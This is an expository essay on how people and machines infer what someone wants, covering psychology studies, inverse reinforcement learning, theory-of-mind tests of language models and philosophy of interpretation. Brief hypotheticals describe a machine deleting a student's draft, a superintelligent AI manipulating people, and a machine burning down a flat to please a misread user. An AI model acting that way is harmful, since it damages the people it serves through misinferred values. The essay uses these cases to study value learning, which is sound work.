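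One reasonable objection is that people may have had hardly any preference between two similar faces, so they had little to misremember. Some may also have noticed the switch and been too polite to say so. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) tested whether better questions would help. People detected 80% of the switches when an interviewer first guided them through recalling how they had made their choice, and 33% without this guidance. So people can know more about their choices than they usually say when someone just asks them why, as Maya's sister does.

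### Reading people who are different

People who can't ask someone what they think often start from their own views, and how well this works depends on how similar the other person is. In the opinion experiment, the predictions of people who used their own method correlated at 0.35 with their own opinions, and the actual similarity between partners was 0.31, so they assumed about the right amount of similarity. Their predictions correlated at 0.50 with their partners' answers, which shows they also knew something about their partners beyond this similarity. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married couples would have predicted each other more accurately if they had assumed complete agreement.

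The method should fail between people whose experience is very different, with each misreading the other. Psychologists long described autistic people as poor at reading minds. Ickes told Bye that researchers in Ghent had used his research method with people diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome, a former diagnosis within the autism spectrum. These participants were somewhat less accurate than a comparison group when they watched strangers talk, though the difference shrank when the conversation had a clear structure, such as an interview. The results don't show how well other people read the participants with Asperger's.

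The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because they experience the world differently. He called this the "double empathy problem". In his view, researchers had noticed only the misunderstandings on the autistic side.

In *Interaction Takes Two* (2016), Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles around to act out an interaction, such as coaxing or mocking. Other people then watched the animations and judged what they showed. Non-autistic viewers interpreted the animations less accurately when autistic people had made them. Also in 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to a researcher who did something such as tell them a joke or keep them waiting. Non-autistic viewers then tried to work out from each reaction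 what the researcher had done, and found this harder when the person was autistic.

These results support half of Milton's claim, that non-autistic people misread autistic people. They give less support to the idea that autistic people read each other especially well, since the autistic viewers in Edey's study showed no clear advantage with animations by other autistic people. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) found better evidence for this idea in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*. They arranged 72 adults in chains of eight, and each person passed a story to the next. Chains of only autistic people kept as many details as chains of only non-autistic people, but mixed chains lost more.

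Crompton and colleagues repeated the study with 311 people at several sites, and published the results in 2025 as *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*. This time the mixed chains did as well as the others. Lucy Livingston and colleagues have also criticized the theory, arguing that researchers define double empathy too loosely and that the evidence for it is less consistent than the theory's popularity suggests.

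Viewers of the triangles had to infer an intention from movement, using their own sense of what coaxing looks like, whereas people in the chains told each other things in words and could be understood without anyone guessing what they wanted. If this difference explains the results, likeness matters most when observers have to interpret silent behavior, and less when the other person can say what she means. That would fit the results from couples, who gained a great deal by asking each other but nothing by imagining the other's perspective. However, nobody has yet compared guessing and asking in large groups of autistic and non-autistic people trying to work out what each other want.

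## Whether machines can learn the assumptions

People often understand each other by assuming that others are like them. A machine can't do this because it has no human experience to draw on. Its designers can instead write the assumptions down for it, have it learn from examples how people turn wants into actions, or train it on what people say about each other.

How well these methods work depends on what counts as success. A machine that watches Maya might correctly predict whether she will run tomorrow, correctly predict what her sister would say she wants, or recover what she really wants. Engineers can check the first by seeing whether Maya runs, and the second by asking her sister. But they can check whether a machine has recovered someone's wants only if they already know those wants, so they usually test this on simulated agents whose reward functions they wrote themselves.

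### Writing the assumptions down

A few written assumptions can predict people's attributions very well. In the experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked item X. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes two hand-written models of these judgments. Both use Bayes' rule to infer the chooser's utilities from a choice. One ranks the choices by the expected utility of X, and the other by the probability that X has the highest utility of any item. When the items were candies, each model's ranking correlated at 0.98 with people's average ranking. When the items were electric shocks, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93.

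Inferring what a person wants is harder, because the assumptions then have to fit the person and not just her observers. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Most people would say he underestimated the work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. But a machine that allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether he underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

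A machine programmed to assume the wrong human bias could do worse. If it assumes that the student cares too much about the short term, it may infer that he enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine a machine designed to help him that deletes his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

A designer who uses this method has to know which biases people have and which one applies in each case. Shah and colleagues think it is hopeless to expect designers to know this about real people, and they tested whether a machine could learn the biases instead.

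### Learning how people plan

Because the theorem rules out learning the planner with no assumptions at all, Shah and colleagues looked for a minimal set. They began by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This makes it harder to explain each of Maya's habits by a planner made up for that habit alone. But it doesn't rule out the sign reversal, since a Maya who always picks the worst option also plans consistently. They therefore added one of two further assumptions:

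- The person is close to optimal, so that she usually does fairly well at getting what she wants.
- The machine knows what the person wanted in some of the situations, and can use these to learn how she plans.

The experiment used simulated agents rather than human data. The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. At each step an agent could stay still or try to move in one of four directions, but it sometimes went sideways instead. One agent planned optimally. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, one of them naive like Alice and the other sophisticated like Beth. Of the other three, one looked only a few steps ahead, one overestimated the chance that its moves would go as intended, and one underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that made random mistakes.

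Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a standard planning method. The network takes a grid and its rewards and returns a policy. When the rewards were known, they could adjust the network until its policy matched the agent's behavior. They could also keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

They combined these two operations differently for the two sets of assumptions. When the machine knew some of the rewards, it learned the planner from 7,000 grids and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. When it knew none, it first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the agent's behavior.

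Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by finding the optimal plan for it and measuring what fraction of the maximum possible true reward that plan earned. The table gives their average results for the six agents without noise and for the six with noise.

| How the machine represents the planner | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal agent | 87% | 47% | 67% |
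| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, starts near optimal and then learns | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning method, assumes an optimal agent | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming a fixed one, as Shah and colleagues had hoped. But the network was a poor planner. When the agent was optimal, the exact method earned 98% of the possible reward, and the learned planners earned between 86% and 89%. The exact method also did better than the learned planners on every biased agent without noise, even though it wrongly assumed these agents were optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The noisy agents are an exception, since the exact method failed badly on several of them.

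A wrong assumption may have done so well partly because the test was easy. Shah and colleagues suggest that if an agent eventually reaches the best square, a machine that assumes the agent acts optimally can identify that square, and going there and staying is nearly the best anyone can do. A machine helping a person with a task it hasn't seen her do would need to know much more about what she wants.

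The same experiment shows how far apart predicting behavior and recovering wants can be. Shah and colleagues also had each method predict the agents' moves after the walls had changed places. One version adjusted the planner and rewards together but didn't start near optimal. It predicted the optimal agent's moves correctly 72% of the time, more often than any other method, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. The exact method predicted only 26% of the moves, little better than picking one of the five at random, and its inferred rewards earned 98%. (Its low accuracy is partly because several moves were often equally good.)

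An engineer who chose between the methods by how well they predicted behavior would therefore have chosen the one with almost worthless rewards. Those rewards worked with the method's own planner but were of no use without it. Better networks might remove much of the loss from approximate planning, so the 2019 scores are a poor guide to what a learned planner could do now. But this problem would remain, because a better network could also make better predictions from the wrong rewards.

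The added assumptions are also harder to justify for people than for simulated agents. Maya may plan sensibly at work and badly at six in the morning, so what a machine learned about her at work could mislead it about her running. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases for different tasks. If the machine has to know what Maya wanted on some occasions, somebody must tell it, using the same kind of judgment the machine was supposed to learn.

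Later work gives another reason to model people's biases correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an example with two rewards, one above and one below, and a hole that makes it risky to go for either. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behavior doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Her bias makes her preference easier to infer, provided the observer knows she is an optimist. This fits Shah and colleagues' recommendation of a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what psychologists already know about human biases.

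### What language models learn from text

A large language model learns to predict text, and people write a great deal about each other's wants and mistakes. It can learn that someone who sleeps through her alarm "meant to go running" much as a child learns this from her father. Nobody has to write the assumption down or even notice they are making it.

Researchers have mostly used questions about beliefs to test what these models learned. In a typical story, someone puts an object in a box and leaves, and someone else moves the object. The model has to say where the first person will look for it. Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) used 40 such tasks and gave a model credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions of the story correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, compared with 20% for earlier OpenAI models.

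Tomer Ullman's *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (2023) showed that small changes to such stories could make a model fail. In one story, a bag contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". The model correctly said that someone who had only read the label would expect chocolate, but it gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. Ullman tested GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but his objection applies to newer models too, because a high score on familiar stories doesn't show how a model will handle an unfamiliar one.

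Hu, Sosa and Ullman, in *Re-evaluating theory of mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), attribute part of the dispute to disagreement about what the tests are for. Some researchers want to know whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others whether it arrives at them in the same way. A model that gives the same answers has succeeded at predicting attributions, whatever method it uses, but the method affects its answers in untested cases.

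Another objection is that a model can describe other agents correctly without acting on that description. *Position: Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models* (2024) distinguishes predicting what a partner will do from responding well to that partner. It reports that models could predict well but respond poorly, even when the partner followed a very simple strategy. So a machine might correctly describe Maya as wanting to run and still be a bad assistant to her.

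New tests keep appearing. *CogToM* (2026) covers 22 models, from Llama 2 (July 2023) to GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) covers 41 models with published weights. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) moves past the classic story of the moved object and uses "epistemic Schelling points". In game theory, a Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. OpenAI and DeepSeek have already released successors to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, so even tests from early 2026 don't cover the strongest current models.

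The classic tests also provide little evidence about wants and errors. The story specifies what each character saw, which determines what that character should believe. A test about Maya's wants and errors would also need an answer key, and its author could get one only from other people's opinions of her.

### Models that expect people to be rational

Liu and colleagues tested how well language models predict what people choose and infer what people want from their choices. For the predictions, they used 9,831 problems from a large collection of people's choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. In one example, the options are \$5 for certain and a 50% chance of \$10.

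The researchers compared each model's predictions with people's choices and with the option that had the highest expected value, which is the average payout over many repetitions. A gamble with a 60% chance of \$10 has an expected value of \$6. A strict maximizer would always choose it over a certain \$5, though many people would prefer the \$5. The table shows correlations for models that reasoned step by step before answering.

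| Whose choices or predictions | Match with people's choices | Match with highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| People | | 0.48 |

All five models predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they actually did. When the models answered without reasoning first, their predictions were less rational but no more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o made less rational predictions that were closer to what people had chosen.

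To test the models' inferences, Liu and colleagues used the 47 choices from the experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp. They had the models compare all 1,081 pairs of choices and turned the results into a ranking. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's when the items were candies and 0.87 when they were shocks. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51.

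For candies, the language model matched people's attributions almost as well as the hand-written models did, although nobody had given it a choice rule or a set of possible utilities. For shocks, its attributions matched people's (0.87) better than they matched those of either hand-written model (0.68 and 0.74). Liu and colleagues suggest that it may use some of the same shortcuts as people.

The original experiment was published in 2017, so the models' training data may have described it. Liu and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have helped, because they had changed the task to comparisons and shuffled the options. These changes make it unlikely that a model copied the published ranking. A model could still have learned from such papers how people tend to reason about choices, but that would also be learning people's assumptions from text.

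Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's mistaken expectation that others will act rationally. If they are right, a model trained to agree with people about what others want will also learn people's mistakes. But the study doesn't compare the models' predictions with people's predictions about the same gambles. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be less affected by risk than they are themselves. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' conclusion, but it doesn't show that the models and people are wrong by the same amount.

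The two tasks also test different things. The candy task involves no uncertainty, so a model could predict that people will choose the candy they like more without predicting that they will calculate the value of a gamble. Neither task involves someone who, like Maya, acts against her own plan. A model trained on many stories about temptation might describe Maya much as her sister does.

All five models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Among them, the more capable models generally predicted more rational choices, but this trend may not have continued. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. As the models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences became more like people's. The large advanced models often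 answered questions about beliefs rationally. However, these experiments tested the models' own choices, and a model might choose like a person without predicting that people will choose that way.

### Combining language models with inverse planning

Inverse planning requires a list of the things someone might want, and nobody has fully explained how people keep this list short. A language model can produce a short list because its training text describes many people in similar situations. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability to set up and run an inverse planning model for each new story.

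In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts to arrange a bouquet with them. The system has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. It begins with a simple model of the state of the roses, what Kavya sees and what she believes. A language model generates a few possibilities for what she sees and believes, and estimates how likely each is given the others. This isn't enough to determine whether she has noticed the damage, so the system gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes the roses are fresh.

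The system decides whether to continue by giving its model $M$ a score for the question $q$:

$$U(M,q) = -H(q) - \alpha|M|$$

$H(q)$ measures how uncertain the answer is, $|M|$ is the number of mental variables in the model, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each variable. With two equally likely answers, $H(q)$ is 0.693, and the total penalty for the two variables is 0.04, so the score is −0.733. This is below the threshold of −0.693, so the system tries a larger model, which includes Kavya's goal and what she does with the roses.

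Suppose the language model now estimates that a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would use these roses with probability 0.95 if she thought they were fresh, and 0.05 if she thought they were damaged. (These two numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule then raises the probability that Kavya thinks they are fresh from 0.50 to 0.95. The uncertainty falls to about 0.20 and the penalty rises to 0.06, which gives a score of −0.26, high enough for the system to stop.

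The estimates of 0.95 and 0.05 reflect the assumption that florists tend to do what serves their goals. If florists tended to act against their goals, the two numbers would be reversed, and the system would conclude that Kavya had seen the damage. Some of the hybrid's assumptions come from its designers, who supplied the general structure of goals, beliefs and actions. Others come from the language model, which supplied the numbers based on what it had learned from text written by people.

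The system answered an average of 80.9% of questions correctly across five test sets, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it used, on its own. When the researchers specified the inverse planning models by hand for each test, it answered 82.7% correctly. The system helped most on a test with very long descriptions, where accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.5%. On a test with short everyday stories, accuracy rose only from 82.4% to 86.9%.

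GPT-4o is no longer current, and a stronger model might need less help. In a later version for the NeurIPS conference, Zhang et al. (2025) claim that the system also outperforms large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also report that the system's confidence resembles people's.

The scoring rule rewards certainty whether or not the system is right. A system that assigned a very high probability to Kavya having seen the damage would score just as well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant possibilities or misjudges how likely they are. The only mental variables the system can add are goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other people's minds. Weakness of will isn't among them, so the system could represent Maya's lapses only through the language model's estimates of what a person with her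 goals would do at six in the morning.

### Inferring wants from other wants

A machine that interpreted all of Maya's actions correctly would still have to work out how she values outcomes she has never had a chance to choose or avoid. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from things that almost everyone wants, such as staying healthy, rather than from anything he has seen the cousin do.

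He argues that human wants look more complicated than they are because many of them serve other wants. For example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. The value of an outcome $o$ to her is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what $o$ is worth to her for its own sake, and each impact is the difference she expects $o$ to make to the value she gets from some other outcome $x_i$. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, and that she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. The flu then costs her 10 points in expectation without the vaccine and 4 with it, so the vaccination is worth 6, unless she also likes or dislikes it for its own sake.

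An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning system that observes Miriam getting a flu vaccine might record only that being vaccinated is rewarding. If she later became immune to the flu, it would keep offering her the vaccine. A system that represented why she wanted the vaccine would instead reduce its value to 0. It could also infer that she would welcome other ways of avoiding the flu, such as a nasal spray she had never heard of.

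The argument works best for outcomes that would affect almost everything a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx uses it to explain how people can predict that others would not want an unprecedented catastrophe. A machine doesn't need to know exactly what Maya values to infer that she wouldn't want one, because it would ruin both her running and her sleep.

It works less well in the other direction, from a particular want to the more basic one behind it. Miriam might get vaccinated to avoid the flu, to visit her grandmother in a nursing home or to satisfy her employer. If she wants to visit her grandmother, she may also want a test for the virus before each visit, but if she is only satisfying her employer, she may not. Observing more of her behavior could narrow down her reason, but the machine would still have to interpret that behavior.

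The formula also doesn't determine how much someone would value a new thing for its own sake. Suppose a new pill gives Maya all the health benefits of running. A machine could work out the value of those benefits from her other wants. But whether she would still want to run depends on how much she values running itself, and her past choices may not show this if running has always brought her those benefits.

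De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that people's brains compute expected values. This supports the claim that many wants depend on other wants, but it doesn't show that all of a person's wants are consistent. Someone can value her health, know what smoking does to it, and still want a cigarette. A machine that assumed her wants were consistent might infer that she doesn't care much about her health, or that she doesn't believe the warnings about smoking.

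De Font-Reaulx himself raises a related question. Suppose someone wants to smoke only because he falsely believes that it does him little harm. If he gives his enjoyment 5 points and the harm to his health 1 point, smoking has a value of 4 to him. If the true harm is 20 points, its value would be −15 once he knew the facts. The formula gives either answer, depending on whether the machine uses his beliefs or the true probabilities. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of the two an AI should act on, and choosing between them adds a normative assumption.

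### What a machine learns from labels

Designers can also train a machine directly on people's judgments about what others want. For example, programmers building the clickbait detector that Armstrong imagined could see from the records what people click on, but they would have to label their 10,000 articles by their own judgment of what readers really want.

Suppose 2,000 of the articles are celebrity gossip, and readers click on all of them often. One team of programmers considers gossip junk and labels all of it clickbait. Another team thinks readers enjoy gossip and labels none of it clickbait. The teams label the other 8,000 articles the same way. Each team trains the same kind of network on most of its labels and tests it on the rest. Both networks might match 95% of the labels in their own tests, but they would disagree about roughly a fifth of the articles.

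The readers' behavior was the same for both teams, so it can't explain why the detectors differ. Each detector has learned what its own team assumes about readers. A score of 95% shows that a detector can predict its team's attributions, but neither team has tested whether those attributions are right. The programmers could ask readers which articles they regretted reading. This would replace some of the programmers' assumptions with the assumption that regret shows what people want, which may well be a better one.

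The detector could also fail on unfamiliar cases, even if the team labels every article correctly. Suppose that in the training articles, every clickbait headline hides the point of the story and every reader who clicks on one goes straight on to another article, while no other article has either feature. The detector could learn to look for either feature and do equally well on the test.

Then a company starts publishing stories that an AI writes for each reader. The headlines are accurate, but readers keep clicking on new stories until three in the morning. A detector that learned to spot misleading headlines will pass these stories, while one that learned to spot stories that keep people clicking will flag them. The old labels don't determine which the detector will do, because every article in the training set had both features or neither.

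People also have to judge new cases, and they may do so using more general ideas, such as the idea that someone who wanted to sleep but kept reading has made a mistake. A machine that learned these ideas, along with the judgments they lead to, might judge new cases as people would. This is a reason to train a machine on people's explanations as well as their labels, though people can be wrong about how they reached a judgment.

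The programmers could label some of the new stories and retrain the detector. But they might disagree about what a reader wants if she stays up until three, says the next day that she loved every story, and looks exhausted. The detector would then have no agreed human judgment to match, and the programmers would have to decide what she wants before they could say whether the detector was right.

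## Whether agreement shows identification or convention

When the programmers decide what a reader who stays up until 3 a.m. wants, they either discover a fact about her or stipulate one. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether there are such facts. Their views suggest three explanations of why Maya's sister and flatmate agree about what she wants. On the tracking account, both have detected a want that Maya has. On the shared-instrument account, they interpret people with the same mental equipment, so they would agree about anyone who behaved like Maya, whatever was going on in that person's mind. On the coordination account, Maya has learned to behave as people like them expect, which makes her easy to interpret.

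### Wants as real patterns

Wants might be real in the way that a pattern in a picture is real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Describing one dot by dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. If the picture shows black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message will do, such as "ten black, ten white and so on, except for dots 57 and 88". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, even if no one has thought of that description.

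Suppose Maya is a little less regular than before, and two friends both know how tired she was each morning last year. One can tell the other which mornings she ran by sending 365 bits, one for each morning. Or he can send the rule "she runs when she is fresh" and list the ten mornings on which it failed. Picking out one morning in 365 takes 9 bits, so if the rule takes 50, the whole message is 140 bits. Maya's mornings contain a real pattern because this message is shorter than the 365-bit list.

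Dennett thinks that talk of beliefs and desires describes patterns of this kind. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick flies at him, but nobody could do it by tracing the light and the nerve signals. Dennett illustrates how much calculation such patterns save with the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a single rule determines whether each cell will be on or off at the next step, based on its current state and how many of its neighbors are on. In principle, a huge arrangement of these cells could play chess. An observer who treated it as a chess player could predict its next move by looking for the best one, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

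Successful predictions count against the idea that people only encourage each other in a shared fiction, a view Dennett thinks the philosopher Richard Rorty might have to defend. Maya's sister could make money by betting on what Maya will do. Astrologers share an elaborate scheme too, but Dennett points out that nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns, only by selling them to others.

However, she would win the same bets on either reading. "She runs when she is fresh" leaves open whether the lie-ins are errors, and adding a weak will to the message takes about as many bits as adding a taste for sleep. The chess-playing cells are ambiguous in the same way. An observer who supposed that they want to be checkmated and always choose the move that helps least would predict the same game.

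Dennett accepts that some ambiguities of this kind have no solution. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her well, but they go wrong on different occasions, and each attributes his own failures to noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. In a case from his earlier work, two people predict a machine's behavior identically but take it for different computers, so they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says the question of which computer it really is has no answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes the same situation with a person in place of the machine. On Dennett's view, observers detect something real in Maya, but it may not include whether her lie-ins are mistakes.

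A forum reply to Armstrong compares a person's values to the files on a hard disk. Someone who simulated the whole computer physically could predict its behavior without mentioning files, and an argument like Armstrong's would prove that the computer had no files. The reply suggests that a rough definition is enough in both cases. Files are what appears in the file viewer, and values are whatever a person's actions serve better than most other possible actions would. This definition rules out perverse Maya, whose reversed values would make her want to set fire to the curtains, though she never does. But it doesn't distinguish weak-willed Maya from choosy Maya, because on either reading, going back to sleep serves her values better than most things she could do at six in the morning.

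### What a correct reading must respect

David Lewis thought that the facts leave less open than Dennett allows. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything in his brain, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. He proposes six constraints on a correct interpretation of Karl. Three of them bear directly on what Maya wants:

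- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and wants should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis would spell this out as choosing an option that has the highest expected value for him.
- **Charity.** Karl should believe and want what he ought to, which in practice means what we would believe and want in his place.
- **Manifestation.** Unless Karl has a reason to deceive people, what he is disposed to say should normally express what he believes.

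The other three mainly concern what his words mean. Lewis takes all six from common sense, and holds that such platitudes implicitly define words like "belief" and "desire". If he is right, some of the premises that Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions are part of what "want" means. Someone who gave them up would mean something else by "want", and so would not have a rival theory of what Maya wants.

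The table applies these constraints to the four readings of Maya, including her remark at breakfast that she should have gone running.

| Reading | Does what is best by her own wants | Wants what an observer would want in her place | Means what she says at breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | One morning in five | Yes, if the observer would want to run even when tired | Yes |
| Choosy | Always | Yes, if the observer would rather sleep when tired | No |
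| Perverse | Four mornings in five | No | No |
| Clockwork | Always | No | No |

Rationalization alone gives strange results. Clockwork Maya satisfies it perfectly because every action is worth zero to her, so none is better than another. Perverse Maya satisfies it more often than weak-willed Maya does, because her reversed values make bed the better option and she usually stays there. Excluding clockwork and perverse Maya requires the other two constraints.

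Weak-willed Maya acts against her wants and choosy Maya doesn't mean what she says, so each violates one constraint. Lewis accepts that when no interpretation satisfies every constraint, several compromises may be equally good, and he gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refuses to believe that two different interpretations of someone's wants could both satisfy every constraint. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo, and his main support for it is that nobody has produced a convincing counterexample.

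Charity also depends on who is interpreting. Lewis anticipates this objection and asks, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a fair answer for one interpreter, but it doesn't help two who disagree, like the liberals and conservatives who saw different true selves in the same people. Lewis's refined version requires only a common set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires, given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's, given his. Karl can then want things we don't because his beliefs differ, or because his upbringing gave him a taste for raw eel. But even if everyone in the flat has the same beliefs about running and sleep, a sister who loves running will attribute different wants to Maya than a flatmate who loves sleep will.

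Maya's sister may not have to refute every rival reading to know what Maya wants. The philosopher Pierre Jacob makes a similar argument about beliefs in *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, on the website Cognition and Culture. The correct answer in the classic false-belief test is that Sally will look for her marble where she left it. Somebody might have told Sally that it had moved, but Jacob thinks a child who never considers this can still be justified in giving that answer. He relies on Tyler Burge's idea that someone with reliable eyesight is entitled to believe what she sees, even if she doesn't know her eyesight is reliable.

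This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem shows that nobody knows what anybody wants, but it works only if people's judgments are reliable. Reliability is harder to establish for judgments about wants than for eyesight, which an optician can test against a chart, because self-reports and later behavior fit both readings of Maya.

### An interpreter that everyone carries

The shared-instrument account starts from Armstrong's claim that preferences are a stance people take toward someone, not a fact about her. He builds on Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. Having a belief could be like having a virus, an objective matter inside the person, or like having style or talent, which depends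 more on the interpreter. Armstrong's view of preferences is close to the second.

Armstrong distinguishes taking a stance to predict someone from taking one to serve her. A Go player facing the program AlphaZero does well to assume that it wants to win, whether or not it really wants anything. Armstrong's "preference stance" is instead meant to find out someone's preferences so that others can satisfy them. Mistakes are easier to discover when the purpose is prediction. If Maya's sister predicts Maya's behavior badly, Maya will sooner or later do something that proves her wrong. But if the sister gives Maya a loud alarm clock and it is a bad present, she may never find out, because Maya will run every day as expected.

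Armstrong thinks a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. In his view, that conclusion would not be wrong, since nothing the AI could observe would contradict it. In Maya's case, the AI would settle on the choosy reading. To serve people as they understand themselves, it would need something like the human interpreter.

The best evidence that people share a way of interpreting behavior is that they agree even about things that have no wants. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. According to *Mind-making practices* (McGeer, 2015), viewers typically explained the movements by what the shapes were thinking, feeling and trying to do, and their explanations were surprisingly similar. The viewers could not have been detecting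 the shapes' wants. But people may still infer wants accurately when there are wants to infer, just as people who see faces in clouds can still recognize real faces.

Donald Davidson's principle of charity suggests that part of the equipment people use to interpret each other could not have been different, as it easily could have been if evolution or upbringing just happened to supply it. Davidson was building on W. V. Quine's argument about translating an unknown language. Suppose people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. A translator could take the word to mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and with enough adjustments elsewhere, both translations would fit everything anyone said. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit all the evidence and still conflict, with no fact to decide between them, which he called the indeterminacy of translation.

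In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that an interpreter must work out what people mean and what they believe together, because she can't learn their beliefs in detail before she understands them. "Gavagai" could mean "teapot" if the speakers consistently mistook rabbits for teapots. Almost any meaning will fit unless the interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly right, an assumption known as charity. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *conceptual schemes*, Davidson therefore thought that other people must largely agree with their interpreter if they have beliefs at all. On this view, charity is not a mere convention like driving on one side of the road, because an interpreter has no alternative to switch to.

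A similar argument works against perverse Maya. She supposedly wants her flat to burn down, yet she buys smoke alarms, runs from flames, and would weep if the building caught fire. Her "wanting" plays the same role in her life that dread plays in other people's. The perverse reading therefore seems to describe an ordinary woman in a language where "want" means "dread", and a machine that burned down her flat to please her would have misinterpreted the word. The theorem doesn't refute this argument, because it treats rewards as numbers and doesn't address what makes a number represent a want. But the argument doesn't rule out choosy Maya, who wants sleep in the ordinary sense of "want".

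Veedrac, the commenter who had objected that competent and incompetent people differ physically, made a related point by comparing reward functions to temperature scales. A scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and neither choice is much simpler, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, the many reward functions that fit a person may only be different ways of writing down what she really likes. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any specific preferences in people, and that he only needs people to have preferences in a subjective sense.

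Davidson had made the same comparison, likening Quine's rival translations to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thinks this makes indeterminacy sound too harmless, since Brown and Jones can make different predictions about Ella. Maya's case differs from the choice of temperature scale for another reason, which is that the two readings of her always give the same predictions but give different answers about whether the alarm clock does her any good. Switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius doesn't change whether someone should turn on the heating.

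### People who make themselves readable

The philosopher Victoria McGeer thinks it is a mistake to see theory of mind mainly as a way of detecting what is already in people's heads. She compares it to chess. As a beginner learns to shape her play by the rules and sensible strategy, she comes to understand other players' moves, and they can understand hers. If an opponent moves a rook diagonally, she tells him that rooks can't do that, rather than looking for the unusual rule he must be following. McGeer argues that people treat each other in much the same way. When Maya does something odd, her sister asks her to explain herself and expects an excuse or a change.

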